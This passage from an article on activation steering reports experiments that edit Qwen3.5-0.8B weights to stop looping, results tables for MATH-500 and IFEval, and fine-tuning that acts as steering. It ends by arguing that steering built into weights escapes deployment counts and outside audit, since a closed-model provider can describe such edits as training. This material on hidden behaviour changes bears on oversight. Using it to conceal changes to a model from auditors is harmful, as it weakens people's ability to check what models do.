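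Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. He used it to look for a small set of strengths that push looping tokens away from u while leaving productive ones nearly unchanged. He tried it with Astra's direction and with one computed automatically from Qwen's answers.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
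| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 60.4% |

The automatic direction did nearly as well as Astra's. However, Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts produced a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers did. Barry's program fitted new strengths for each direction, which may have compensated for a slightly worse direction.

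In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) found that ordinary training can also act as steering. He fine-tuned only the 140 to 139,750 weights with the largest gradients, which took between two and nine minutes on one GPU. The changes were concentrated in weights whose inputs have almost the same value for every token. If such an input is always close to 3 and the edit adds (0, 0.5, 0) to its column of weights, every token gains about (0, 1.5, 0), which is a fixed steering vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to these inputs.

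When the model could write up to 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%, but with a limit of 4,096, Syed's scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. A few minutes of training was thus a strong alternative to the steering-like edit, as sceptics would expect, but combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's at half strength worked better than either alone, reaching 62.2% at the longer limit.

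Goedecke had allowed six months for practical uses of steering to emerge, and the edit appeared about two weeks before that period ended. It produced a real gain on tasks people care about, but did so by repairing a fault in a very small model. Astra could not meaningfully improve the maths of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops. Takehi and colleagues concluded that such an edit can remove an obstacle to an ability but can't add one the model lacks.

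### Why a count of deployments would miss some steering

The edited Qwen model is an ordinary file of weights, so any program that runs Qwen can run it without a steering option or a separate vector. A count of deployments based on software that changes activations would not include it. Strictly defined, activation steering leaves the weights unchanged, so this model doesn't qualify, but the calculation inside it is the same as with steering.

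Storing a vector in this way lets the edited model work with shared batches and normal caching, because every customer gets the same weights. The developer can no longer switch the vector off for one request, but that hardly matters for a repair that everyone wants. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes another way to build a change in behaviour into the weights. It fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtracts one set of weight changes from the other, and adds or removes the result. The method works like a difference in means, but with weights instead of activations, and its uses include reducing sycophancy.

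With an open model, outsiders can compare the new weights with the old and may notice that a change is unusually small and simple. Syed's experiment shows that they still can't tell whether the change came from contrasting activations or from a short training run. With a closed model, outsiders can't compare the weights, and the provider can truthfully describe the change as part of the model's training.

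Context distillation can also train a prompt's effects into a model's weights. But most prompting is easy to find, since interfaces have a field for prompts and some companies publish theirs. A count of visible deployments is therefore only a lower bound for both methods, and it probably misses a much larger share of steering.
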